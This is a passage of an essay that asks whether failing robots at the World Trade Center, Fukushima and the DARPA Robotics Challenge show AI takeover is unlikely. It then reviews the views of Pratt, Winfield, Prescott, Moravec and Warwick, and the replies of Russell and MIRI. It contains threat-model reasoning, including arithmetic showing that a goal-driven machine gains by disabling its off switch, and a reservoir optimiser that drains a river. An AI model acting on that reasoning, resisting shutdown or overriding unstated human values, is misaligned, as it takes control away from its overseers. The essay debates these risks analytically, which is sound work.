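Failures in these studies did not usually wreck the robot. Carlson's *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004) found that people could repair two-thirds of the failures in one group of cases on the spot. But in another study, 94% of the failures stopped the robot's work until somebody repaired it. This is more useful evidence than the MTBF for anyone who expects hostile robots to fail, because it shows how much the machines depended on nearby people who wanted them to work.

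Robin Murphy saw robots break down and get stuck at the World Trade Center in September 2001, when her team from the University of South Florida took them there in the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes machines the size of a shoebox, all controlled by operators outside, that crawled into gaps too small or too hot for a person or a dog. A metal rod jammed one robot's track, and another robot lost a track, probably because the heat had softened the rubber. A larger wireless robot lost its radio link seven minutes into its only run. Its safety rope broke when the team tried to haul it out, and they never got the robot back. Most of the robots trailed a tether, which a person had to pull or adjust more than twice a minute.

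The robots went out eight times in the first ten days, and rescuers used them on four of those occasions, for an average of less than seven minutes in each gap. Murphy still judged that they performed well, because they reached places nothing else could and the rescue workers accepted them. The searchers on site also made mistakes, identifying only one of the three sets of human remains visible in one camera view despite watching the video repeatedly.

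Some kinds of robot were much more reliable than others. Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, in *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (2005), contrasted field robots, which were out of action about half the time, with NASA's planetary rovers, which were very reliable and very expensive. *Planning to Fail*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, describes the cheaper sort as needing teams of graduate students or engineers "to coddle them in the days and hours before a brief demonstration". Manufacturers of factory arms claimed a mean time between failures of 40,000 to 100,000 hours, according to Sickler's *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (2019). Sickler was sceptical about how well whole production cells performed, and manufacturers have an incentive to quote high figures. Even so, the lowest claim is 5,000 times the 8 hours that Carlson and Murphy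 first measured. A factory arm does the same job in the same place every day, while a rescue robot has to cope with mud, heat and paper.

### Robots at Fukushima

A well-known test of robots in the field began on March 11, 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and led to three meltdowns. Radiation kept people out of the reactor buildings, and the plant had no digital monitoring, so nobody outside could tell what was happening. Brooks's company iRobot donated six robots, which it expected to become too contaminated to return.

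Brooks wrote in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* that four PackBots opened doors, sent back pictures of pipes and pressure dials, and measured radiation. Sometimes they worked in pairs so that one could relay the other's signal. Two larger robots cleared debris and ran an industrial vacuum cleaner. Operators chose the routes and gave detailed instructions for each unusual door handle, but the robots could plan a path, right themselves after a tumble and retrace their steps if they lost contact. Satoshi Tadokoro, a Japanese roboticist whose own machines arrived later, said the plant's shutdown would have taken considerably longer without the PackBots.

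The robots' wider record from 2011 is also better than their reputation. Kawatsuma counted more than 20 robots and dozens of operations during the emergency in *Nuclearized Robotics*, a review for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. Two robots did not return, and radiation caused no accidents. There were many smaller failures. A tracked robot named Quince failed to install a water gauge in a basement on June 24, and obstacles on a staircase stopped it a month later.

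In *Emergency response to the nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants*, Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues describe how they prepared the robot Quince. They tested its electronics with gamma rays and found that they would last more than 100 hours at the expected dose. Tests at a similar plant showed that radio would not work reliably inside the buildings, so they connected the robot by cable. On October 20, Quince climbed to the top floor of unit 2, but it damaged the cable on its way back and got stuck on the third floor.

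Robots did much worse when they were sent to find the melted fuel. In March 2016, *Fukushima's ground zero* (Sheldrick and Funakoshi) reported that they had "died". In Newsweek's version of the story, Masuda, an executive of the plant's owner, TEPCO, explained that radiation destroyed a robot's wiring as soon as it got close. A replacement that could do only one job took two years to develop.

The next year TEPCO sent a cleaning robot into unit 2 to clear the way for a second, scorpion-shaped robot. According to TEPCO (2017), the cleaning robot had covered a fifth of the planned area when its camera went dark after about two hours. The second robot followed a week later, but one of its tracks stuck about three metres short of the goal, according to World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel*, and TEPCO disconnected its cable and left it there. In January 2018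 the company completed a survey of the same reactor with a camera on the end of a telescopic pipe, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco surveys interior of unit 2 containment vessel* (2018).

Work at the plant is still slow. TEPCO began examining the inside of unit 2 with a robotic arm on October 2, 2026. By then the company had removed about 0.9 grams of fuel debris in two attempts, as Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reported.

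These failures are good evidence that harsh environments disable robots, but weak evidence that people would beat robots in a fight. Engineers used robots at Fukushima because the radiation would have killed or injured people. In one building, Brooks saw readings so high that a person could have spent only a few minutes a year there. A robot that broke down there after two hours would have failed at its job but still lasted longer than a person could. Munroe imagined his robots in offices and corridors, where people have the advantage.

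### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

Brooks visited Fukushima on April 25, 2014, about six months before he wrote his post on malevolent AI. Gill Pratt led the group. He managed the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster robots run by the US Defense Department's research agency. The finals took place in Pomona, California, on June 5 and 6, 2015. Twenty-five teams qualified and 23 competed for a first prize of $2 million.

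Each robot had an hour on each of the two days to complete a course with eight tasks:

- drive a car along a short course;
- get out of the car;
- open a door and go through it;
- turn a valve through a full circle;
- cut a hole in a sheet of drywall with a power tool;
- do a surprise task, which was throwing a lever on the first day and moving a plug between sockets on the second;
- cross either a field of cinder blocks or a field of light debris;
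- climb a flight of stairs.

Some accounts of the DARPA Robotics Challenge list nine tasks. The robotics consultant Brad Templeton lists nine in Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015) because he separates opening the door from walking through it, but he also reports that one team earned "all 8 points". *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon (WPI-CMU) scored 14 out of a possible 16 points over the two days, a maximum of eight a day.

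The operators sat in a garage on the other side of the fairground and could not see the course. Once a robot went through the door, the organisers slowed its connection to 9,600 bits per second, about the speed of an old telephone modem. A much faster link opened for one second at a time, at intervals of up to 30 seconds. The organisers also dropped some packets of data and delivered others out of order. They wanted to imitate a disaster site and to stop teams from simply steering the robots by remote control. A typical operator waited for a burst of pictures and 3D scans, told the robot where to put its hand, and waited for another burst to see whether it had worked. Some robots could do more by themselves, such as cutting a circle once somebody had shown them where.

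In *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (Robohub, 2015), Andra Keay, head of the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, compared the finals with the trials held 18 months earlier. The table also includes Templeton's information about the safety lines.

| | Trials, December 2013 | Finals, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 16 | 23 |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes per task | One hour for all eight tasks |
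| Power | Through a tether | On board |
| Safety line to catch falls | Yes | No |
| Link to operators | Constant | Degraded for much of the course |
| Teams that scored any points | 13 | 19 |
| Teams with more than half the points | 3 | 10 |

The share of teams with more than half the points rose from 19% to 43%, although the test was much harder. Three teams got all eight points in one of their two runs. KAIST, from South Korea, won with a time of 44 minutes. IHMC, a research institute in Florida, came second, and Carnegie Mellon's own team came third. KAIST's robot could switch from walking to rolling on wheels, and Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP moved on tracks. Of the top three, only IHMC's robot relied on walking. It was an Atlas, a humanoid that Boston Dynamics had built and DARPA had lent to several teams.

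Most of the humanoids fell, and no walking humanoid that fell got up again. CHIMP was the only robot that righted itself. Teams that needed people to rescue their robot took a ten-minute penalty. One fall broke a fluid line and put the robot out of the contest. Keay thought doors had stopped more robots than any other obstacle. Some robots stood in front of the door for most of their run, and others fell while opening it or going through it. MIT's Atlas earned a point by falling across a finish line. IHMC's Atlas completed the course and then fell while waving to the crowd.

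### "Keep their doors closed"

Brooks was at the finals, and Keay quoted his advice that people worried about a robot apocalypse only had to "keep their doors closed". He was joking, and the argument is much cruder than the one in Brooks's post. Keay wrote that anyone afraid of robots "killing us in our sleep" could sleep a little sounder.

Later that month, *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse*, an essay Scientific American reprinted from The Conversation, made the same point at greater length. It told readers worried by Hawking and Musk to watch footage of the contest. Its writer thought the footage "mercilessly" punctured the myth of AI's supreme power, and advised anyone chased by a crazed robot to go into a room and shut the door.

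The writer made the robots look worse than they were, saying that the winner completed "only eight of the nine tasks" when the winner, KAIST, completed every task. The writer also claimed that all but three teams failed to get out of the car, but at least four succeeded: the three with perfect runs and WPI-CMU, which lost points only on the cutting task.

The reasoning behind the writer's joke was that skill at one task doesn't imply skill at others, a warning Moravec and Brooks also gave. A machine that can multiply 82 by 17 may not be able to manage a door. The warning is fair, but by the same reasoning, a machine's clumsiness with doors is little evidence of how it will handle financial markets, politicians or weapons design, the dangers Hawking and his co-authors had listed a year earlier.

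The essay ended with Jaron Lanier's point that computers had become more powerful but no more reliable. The time between failures had not changed much in 40 years, so a conquered human race would only have to wait for the next system crash. Waiting would work if the conqueror were a single computer that nobody could restart, but the essay gave no reason to expect one.

### What went wrong in Pomona

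Templeton warned people who joked that they need not fear their robot overlords yet not to be fooled by the falls. Robots had fallen constantly during development, but the trials had produced few good videos because a safety line caught them each time. The finals looked worse partly because the organisers had removed the lines. He asked readers to look at the trend, especially at how much less remote control the robots needed after 18 months. But he wrote that robots that could do such tasks autonomously were not "anywhere close", and he thought even the slow data link was too generous for real use.

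The WPI-CMU team was also unhappy with the coverage. DARPA's own video of the falls had 140,000 views in a month, and one from the magazine IEEE Spectrum had 1.4 million. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues called the dominant messages, including "robots fall down", superficial. They collected the teams' reports of what had gone wrong and compared them with the videos.

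Human operators caused much of the trouble. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a rescue by humans. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that robots had fallen because they moved too fast, but hurrying had caused problems for the operators. The researchers had expected the robots to be the problem, but after the contest they thought it was the operators, whom they also credited with the robots' good performance.

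The division of labour explains how both could be true. Every robot was partly autonomous and partly teleoperated. Typically, an operator marked an object in a picture, the robot planned its steps, walked there and kept its balance, and the operator corrected it if necessary. No robot could carry out an instruction such as "turn valve 204" on its own. Most teams had written one plan for each task because they knew in advance what the door handle and the car would be like.

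Such plans failed easily. KAIST had problems because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. A Japanese robot fell after a four-centimetre error in its estimate of the ground level. Three of the strongest teams had software bugs that extensive testing on copies of the course had not caught. No robot held the stair rail or put a hand on a wall to steady itself. Atkeson and colleagues remarked, "Even drunk people are smart enough to use nearby supports." Programmers avoid extra points of contact because each one makes the balance calculations harder.

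WPI-CMU's Atlas robot also broke down often, with a mean time between failures of "hours or, at most, days". Carlson and Murphy had found about the same a decade earlier in much simpler machines. Atlas's two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. The team could not repair the robot themselves, so they often ran it with broken parts.

Yet this robot attempted every task on both days without falling or needing a rescue, which no other robot managed. The team moved it slowly, taking a step every four seconds, and finished the first run about 30 seconds inside the limit. They also wrote software to predict falls. It used the position and speed of the robot's centre of mass, and any force pushing on the body, to estimate whether the robot could still come to rest over its feet. If the robot was close to being unable to, it froze and waited for an operator. On the second day a forearm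 failed during the cutting task and wedged the drill into the wall, which pushed the robot backwards. The software stopped the robot before it fell, and the operators recovered it. The robot lost the point for that task and went on to the next.

So a robot with unreliable parts could still be reliable if it had cautious software and good operators. This makes the falls weaker evidence against an AI takeover than they appear. A fall caused by a rushed operator or a poor plan reflects the limits of that operator or planner, and a more capable controller might have done better with the same body. The people warning about AI were assuming a very capable controller. Still, greater intelligence could not have fixed Atlas's hardware, which was too top-heavy and had arms too weak for the robot to get up reliably.

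Atkeson and colleagues agreed with some of the criticism. "There is something wrong with robotics," they wrote. Many videos showed convincing robots, but most robots performed poorly in tests that researchers did not control, and none could have coped with a site like Fukushima. WPI-CMU and IHMC had both skipped most of the tasks at the rehearsal because the rules forbade safety lines, and the WPI-CMU team believed that one fall could destroy its robot. But Atkeson and colleagues also pointed out that autonomous cars were now appearing on real roads after DARPA had held three challenges for them. They expected "dramatic improvements" from humanoids too if DARPA held more contests.

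## What other roboticists concluded from the same experience

Gill Pratt, who ran the DARPA Robotics Challenge, watched robots fall over for two days in Pomona and was no more afraid of them than Brooks was, but he thought they were about to improve very quickly. Other roboticists disagreed even more. Alan Winfield and Tony Prescott thought the fear of superintelligence was overblown, though neither based his argument much on robots falling over. Hans Moravec and Kevin Warwick, whose robots were just as clumsy, expected machines to overtake humanity.

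### Gill Pratt on cameras and legs

Shortly before he left DARPA, Pratt told Defense One in *Here's What The Military's Top Roboticist Is Afraid Of* (August 2015) that malware could not make the contest robots dangerous, because they were laboratory prototypes and "their physical power is actually very low". Useful versions were "many, many years off", since they had to become cheaper, more effective and more reliable. He thought people feared robots because robots have legs and could come and get them. "The danger is not in the legs," he said. "It's in the camera and the microphone." People already carry both everywhere in their phones and trust somebody else to check the software.

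In *You Should Be More Scared of Smartphones Than Robots*, the trade journalist Crowe (2015) turned this into a ranking that Pratt had not given. Crowe also argued that robots are fragile. The Atlas robot had recently run through the woods, but it would be easy to disable because it was on a tether, and people had already destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot. Pratt had said only that the prototypes were weak, which does not imply that later robots would be.

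Pratt took armed machines more seriously. The Phalanx gun on warships has to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person could decide, so it checks that the target is too small and fast to have anyone inside. Where there is time, Pratt wanted a person to make the decision "for a number of years to come". But he opposed the ban on autonomous weapons that Musk and Hawking had called for that summer, partly because such weapons might avoid mistakes that frightened soldiers make.

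Pratt was optimistic about progress because robots can share what they learn. When one connected robot works out how to grab something, he told Defense One, "suddenly all of them know how to do it, too". Malware could infect them all through the same connection. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, Pratt (2015) argued that this sharing and deep learning could reinforce each other and produce "explosive growth". The title refers to the rapid diversification of animal life about 540 million years ago, perhaps because eyes had evolved. He thought machines were now beginning to see. He could not say when the change would come, but he expected it to be fast. If he was right, decades of slow progress with individual robots would be a poor guide to the next decade.

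### Alan Winfield and faster-than-light travel

Winfield co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England. In March 2014 he responded to a prediction by Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, that machines would outsmart people by 2029. In *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield argued that intelligence is several abilities, including the ability to guess what other people believe. He wrote that adults acquire their intelligence through years of development and care, which roboticists had barely begun to imitate. He also argued that computing power alone would not help, just as a pile of marble does not make a cathedral, and that no machine could apply what it had learned in one setting to a completely different problem.

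He also argued that human intelligence is embodied: minds and bodies evolved together, and engineers would have to design them together, which nobody knew how to do. This argument is the best link between roboticists' experience and the question of AI takeover. If a mind needs a good body, general intelligence depends on progress in robotics, and people who know how slow that progress is have some idea how long it will take. But language models have since learned to do a wide range of intellectual work without a body, which counts heavily against the strict version of his claim.

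*Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, which Winfield published in the *Guardian* in August 2014, rejected the idea that ever-cleverer machines would overwhelm humanity as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), he accused people who gave such warnings of "privileging the hypothesis", or singling out one possibility for attention before there is enough evidence to choose it over the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had coined the phrase. Winfield asked readers to imagine somebody raising the possibility of faster-than-light travel within a century and then describing all the nightmares that might follow from its misuse. By the end, he argued, readers would want to forget climate change and stop the research at once.

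The warning is useful because a frightening story makes an event seem likelier than it is. But the comparison to faster-than-light travel is weak, because nobody has ever seen anything travel faster than light, while billions of human brains produce general intelligence with a kilogram or so of ordinary matter. Companies were also spending large sums on AI in 2014, when no industry was building faster-than-light engines.

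Winfield answered part of this in a later book chapter, which extends his forecast to 2039 and 2049. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, he suggested that AGI might be even further away than faster-than-light travel, because physicists at least have candidate designs consistent with general relativity, while nobody has a theory of general intelligence. Evolution produced human beings without a theory, and Winfield responded to this point by working out how much energy it would take to do the same thing on a computer.

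### The price of evolving a mind

Artificially evolving an AI equivalent to a human would take roughly 200 years of humanity's entire energy supply, according to Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human equivalent AI*. In artificial evolution, a computer generates many designs, tests them, keeps the best and varies them to make the next generation. Winfield wrote the energy needed as *E = gpe*, where *g* is the number of generations, *p* the number of creatures in each and *e* the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. He estimated that a simulated robot with 302 neurons, as many as a nematode worm, uses about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times as much as the worm. Scaling up to a human brain gave him an *e* of about 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). He multiplied this by a million, a figure he called very optimistic, to cover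 all the generations, populations, co-evolving species and failed runs. The total was 100,000 exajoules, compared with the roughly 539 that the world used in 2010.

Winfield admitted that the numbers were crude, but the larger problem is that they apply only to evolving a mind from scratch. Companies later trained neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing, which, like evolution, avoids the need for a theory, and which lets the machine start from what people already know. Another comparison in his chapter also works against him. Lee Sedol burned about 170 Calories during a two-hour game against AlphaGo, and the machine used around 50,000 times more energy but still won.

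Winfield had much better evidence about robots themselves. In *Robot Bodies and how to Evolve them*, Winfield (2014) reported that after 20 years in the field he could count the physical robots with evolved bodies on one hand, and that all of them were simple. As far as he knew, researchers had evolved them all only in simulation and built just the winning design. Designs that work in simulation often do badly in the real world. He had found flaws in every simulation-based paper he reviewed over the previous couple of years, and admitted that one of his own most cited papers had the same flaws.

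Engineers at the University of Cambridge ran into similar limits with a "mother" robot that designed and built "children" on its own. The children were too simple to become mothers, but the university's *How we built a robot that can evolve* says there is "no reason why this couldn't happen in the future". The gap between simulation and reality has since narrowed for some tasks. In November 2026, Robohub reported a training method that lets swarms of robots reliably use behaviour they learned in simulation.

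### Five ifs

The chapter also lists what would have to happen before superintelligence became a danger:

- people build an AI equivalent to a human;
- the AI comes to understand fully how it works;
- it uses this understanding to make itself superintelligent;
- it starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice;
- people fail to pull the plug.

Winfield concluded that the risk was "not impossible" but improbable. He argued that an AI as clever as most people would not be able to redesign itself, because it would need to know everything its designers knew and then notice something they had missed. He also expected each gain in intelligence to be harder than the last, which would slow self-improvement.

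A chain of uncertain steps is less likely than any one of them, so this argument is sensible if every step is necessary. But two of the steps are not, because human engineers could keep improving an AI that didn't understand how it worked, as they already did with chess programs. Further gains may become harder, but Winfield had no measurements to settle that question and couldn't have obtained any from the machines he had built.

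He was less relaxed than Brooks. He wanted people to be "cautious and prepared", and proposed that robotics and AI research should require ethical approval, as research on human subjects does. At a public debate in October 2014, he said that robotics was too important to leave to free-market capitalism. He worried that his colleagues' inventions would enrich the top 0.1% instead of reaching the people who needed them most.

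### Tony Prescott's human–machine teams

Prescott, who directed the Sheffield Centre for Robotics, hardly mentioned robots in *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind*, which the World Economic Forum published in January 2015. He argued that people will always use better AI to improve themselves, so a hostile machine would have to outwit humans together with "whatever loyal AI-tech we are able to command". He thought this combination would beat either humans or machines alone, and noted that the best chess players were teams of people and computers.

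This is a serious argument against the usual picture of one superintelligence facing an unaided human race. It depends on the friendly machines being about as capable as the hostile one and staying loyal. Bostrom's book is largely about how hard it would be to ensure that loyalty. The chess example is also out of date, because programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

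Prescott also thought machines were far from human intelligence. Nobody had won the $25,000 Loebner Prize for a chatbot that could pass as human, and he was unimpressed by a 2014 contest, organised by Kevin Warwick, in which a program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. He discussed a newer test that asks a machine to write a story to order, for example one with an alien abduction and a talking cat, which chatbots now do in seconds. Prescott doubted even then that this was a good test of creativity, but he expected that for a long time such tests would show only how far machines had to go.

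### Moravec, Warwick and the machines that would replace us

Moravec's Stanford robot, the Cart, was slower than the robots that fell over in Pomona. It moved about a metre at a time, then stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed its camera images. Brooks, then a graduate student, helped with the experiments. He decided that building a detailed internal map was the wrong way to make a robot, and turned to insects as a model. Moravec decided that the computer was too slow, but the cost of computing was falling every year.

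His estimates of the brain's computing power followed from this diagnosis. In *Mind Children*, he predicted that intelligent machines would become humanity's descendants and eventually replace it. In *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999), he expected general-purpose robots to have minds comparable to a lizard's by about 2010, a mouse's by 2020, a monkey's by 2030 and a human's by 2040. He also expected companies run entirely by robots to outcompete those that employed people. He thought humans would live comfortably for a while on taxes from robot industry, as the machines expanded into space and developed beyond what people could follow or control.

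Moravec welcomed this future, so it is not quite an AI takeover, which happens against human wishes. But it only requires businesses to choose cheaper labour, not robots to hate humans or rise up. Moravec was also practical, and in 2003 he helped found Seegrid, which makes driverless vehicles for moving goods around warehouses. His timetable for robots was too optimistic, as nobody was selling a general-purpose robot in 2010.

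Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was much gloomier. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he described a world in 2050 where machines rule and keep people as labourers. His robots were small wheeled vehicles that used ultrasound to sense obstacles and learned by trial and error to avoid them. In one experiment, a robot in Reading sent what it had learned over the internet to another in the United States. Warwick argued that humans dominate the earth because they are the most intelligent creatures on it, and that machines could become more intelligent and would then dominate.

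Warwick's robots support very little of this. They showed that a simple machine can learn and can copy what it has learned to another machine, which people cannot do. The claim about dominance comes from a comparison between humans and other animals, which requires no experience of building robots. As a remedy, Warwick proposed that people merge with machines, and he had surgeons put electronics in his own arm. Prescott also expected people to use AI to improve themselves, but he saw this as a reason not to panic.

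### What a roboticist is qualified to judge

All five knew that the robots of their time worked poorly. They disagreed about why, and about what would happen once computers improved. Five outspoken people cannot show what most roboticists believed, but they show that someone can spend years working with fragile robots and still expect to be replaced by machines.

Working with robots teaches people how hard particular tasks are. A roboticist who tries a new grip finds out within seconds whether it works, and can try again a thousand times. Research on expertise suggests that expert judgement becomes good through this kind of quick, repeated feedback, which forecasters of AGI don't get. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive were generally unreliable and overconfident.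 Their conclusion applies equally to Winfield's date of 2049 and Moravec's date of 2040.

Practical experience also helps in judging how long a working prototype takes to become a product. Pratt's "many, many years" has held up well. In February 2026, almost eleven years after the finals, Semafor's *Toyota deploys Agility humanoids at Canadian plant* reported that a car factory was leasing seven humanoids to carry bins, after testing them for a year. Pratt, who now runs the Toyota Research Institute, told IEEE Spectrum that April that what had changed was "actually not about humanoids" (reprinted by the blog climateerinvest, 2026). Toyota Research Institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up* summarises his view that better AI is driving the progress, while weak reasoning, scarce data and cycles of hype still hinder large-scale use.

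Roboticists can't learn from this experience what a machine much more capable than any yet built would do, because nobody has watched such a machine pursue a goal or tried to switch one off. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, objected that newspaper articles pointing to the limits of present AI missed Bostrom's point, which was about later systems. Roboticists can still make good arguments about those systems, as Prescott did, but their experience of building robots doesn't give those arguments any authority. Pratt was careful not to claim that authority when he raised the problem of protecting the information that robots collect. He admitted that he didn't know how to solve it, and added that such questions "aren't specific to the robotics field".

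## The reply that danger comes from competent decisions, not malice

Brooks took part in the Edge discussion of Lanier's essay in November 2014, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, replied to him there. The title of Russell's comment, "Of Myths and Moonshine", alludes to Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story against Brooks's talk of "centuries", but most of his comment was about why a machine with no ill will might be dangerous. FHI, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, reprinted the central passage as a description of its own position.

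### Russell's argument about objectives

Russell agreed that many arguments for worrying about AI were bad, especially those that relied on faster chips or on consciousness and evil intent arising spontaneously. He thought many people in the discussion had answered those arguments and ignored the better ones. His own concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

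"Quality" has a technical meaning here. A designer gives the system a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each action it could take, the system averages those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

*EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)*

*P(o | a)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the system takes action *a*, and *U(o)* is the number the utility function gives that outcome. The system picks the action with the highest total of *P(o | a)* × *U(o)* over all outcomes. Better sensors, more data and faster search improve its estimates of *P* and let it consider more actions. They don't change *U*, which the designer specified, so if *U* leaves out something people care about, a more intelligent system will leave it out too.

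Russell saw two problems with this. Human values are very hard to pin down, so the utility function may be wrong. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help with its task.

Simple arithmetic shows where the second preference comes from. Suppose a machine completes its task nine times out of ten if it keeps running, and there is a one-in-five chance that somebody switches it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it can disable the switch without otherwise lowering its chance of success, that chance rises to 90%. Even with no fear of death, a machine that compares the two plans will disable the switch unless its utility function penalizes doing so. This reasoning applies only to a machine that can represent its own off switch and do something about it, and a Roomba can do neither.

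### A reservoir with one variable missing

Russell described the first problem mathematically. A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the other variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may hate the result. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people get exactly what they ask for.

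A hypothetical town puts a program in charge of its reservoir and tells it to earn as much as possible. Every day the program divides 100 units of water among irrigation, a bottling plant and the river below the dam, so *n* is 3. Irrigation brings in $3 a unit, up to the 60 units that the pipes can carry, and bottling brings in $2 a unit. The objective therefore depends on two variables, and *k* is 2. Nobody mentioned the river because nobody had thought of emptying it. But the townspeople would pay $10 a unit to keep the first 20 units in the river, for the fish and the wells, and they don't mind losing the rest.

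| Irrigation | Bottling | River | Income (what the program maximises) | Value to the town, river included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 40 | $160 | $360 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | $190 | $390 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | $220 | $420 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | $240 | $340 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | $260 | $260 |

The program has no attitude towards fish, but the best plan by its measure leaves the river dry, because the program could have sold any water left there.

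A weak program finds only the first two improvements, and both make the town better off. The same objective does harm only once the program is good enough to reach the last two rows. Brooks later argued that annoying machines would come long before dangerous ones and that people would adjust. In this example, people would have had nothing to complain about until the river began to fail.

The town could add a rule that the river must get 20 units. The program would then leave exactly 20, and it would also change anything else the town had forgotten to restrict, such as the water's temperature or the hour of its release, if doing so raised income.

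Russell wrote only that this happens "often". The program drains the river for two reasons: irrigation uses the same water, and the town asked for as much money as possible. It has no reason to change things that don't affect income, such as the dam's paint. If the town had asked for $200 a day, the program could have stopped there with 30 units still in the river. So the argument is strongest for a system that maximises without limit and controls resources that people need for other things. A machine with power over much of the economy would control such resources almost everywhere, so it could do more damage than a program that runs a single dam.

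In January 2015, in an essay for Edge, Russell complained that AI researchers treated a bad utility function as somebody else's fault, an excuse we would never accept from a person. He proposed that machines learn what people value by watching what they do, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell admitted that people are hard to learn from because they are inconsistent and weak-willed, but he pointed to the enormous written record of what they do and how they feel about it. Companies would have to solve part of the problem anyway to sell household robots and self-driving cars.

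He later set out three principles in Scientific American. The machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, it should begin uncertain about what those values are, and it should learn about them from people's choices. A reservoir program built this way would be uncertain whether the town cared about the river, so it would have a reason to ask before emptying the river.

Russell wanted the field to change its goals, and he said nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research. His practical advice was therefore closer to Brooks's than the tone of the exchange suggests.

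### MIRI's three misconceptions

In January 2015, MIRI answered both Brooks and the philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed Bostrom's book in *The New York Review of Books* the previous October. Searle is best known for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a computer can give clever answers without understanding anything. Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014) listed him and Lanier among several prominent people challenging the usual story about recent progress in AI.

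MIRI praised Brooks for dispelling myths about current AI but thought that he and Searle had barely addressed Bostrom's ideas. The first of three misconceptions it listed was confusing worries about future general systems with worries about present narrow ones. "Nobody's asking whether a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots could take over the world," it wrote, above a drawing from Munroe's xkcd. It compared Brooks's reply to telling someone worried about climate change that it is snowing outside. MIRI had no need to dispute Brooks's examples of what a Roomba doesn't know, which were accurate.

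The second misconception was confusing how bad an event would be with how soon it would happen. MIRI called Brooks's point about aircraft landing on branches "entirely correct", and agreed that faster computers would not produce intelligence by themselves. But it thought these points counted against Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level machines in about 15 years, not against Bostrom, who was less confident than most experts that they would come soon. Kaj Sotala, whose study of forecasts Brooks had cited, also found Brooks's confidence odd.

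MIRI wanted to start early because it thought a safe general system would probably be harder to build than an unsafe one. If AGI is 200 years away and safe AGI is 250 years away, the long timeline is not very reassuring, because unsafe AGI could still come first. MIRI quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who said that security usually lags behind new capabilities because researchers find it uninteresting until the capability exists, and companies see it as a cost that brings in no money.

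This answers Brooks only if work done now would still be useful for machines nobody can yet design. People sympathetic to MIRI disagreed about that. In the forum thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI [LINK]*, one commenter agreed with most of Brooks's post and called safety research "probably mostly premature". Another thought that much of the work, but not all, would have to wait until people knew which approaches were promising. That commenter did not endorse Brooks's call to relax.

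The third misconception was that a dangerous machine would have to be malevolent. Searle had argued this more explicitly than Brooks. He held that real malice requires consciousness, which computers lack, and that without beliefs or desires they cannot set out to destroy anyone.

MIRI replied that Bostrom's argument did not need any of this. He was describing a system that becomes very good at planning and at testing scientific theories, abilities that companies have good reason to build. Such a system could end up treating people as resources or competition just by carrying out the plans it rated highest. In a note added that February, MIRI pointed out that Bostrom had expressly left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, in a passage that Searle did not mention.

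Searle had also conceded that a person could easily program robots to kill every human they recognised. The robots' lack of feeling would not make the victims any safer. So consciousness seems irrelevant to how much damage a machine can do, though it may affect who deserves the blame.

MIRI also compared a dangerous AI to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, just by being good at seizing limited resources. The comparison works well against Searle, but a rat or a weed has a body that can feed, repair and copy itself in the wild, and software does not. An engineer who has spent a career trying to give machines a fraction of a rat's physical abilities could reasonably object that MIRI took those abilities for granted.

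### Deep Blue and Knight Capital

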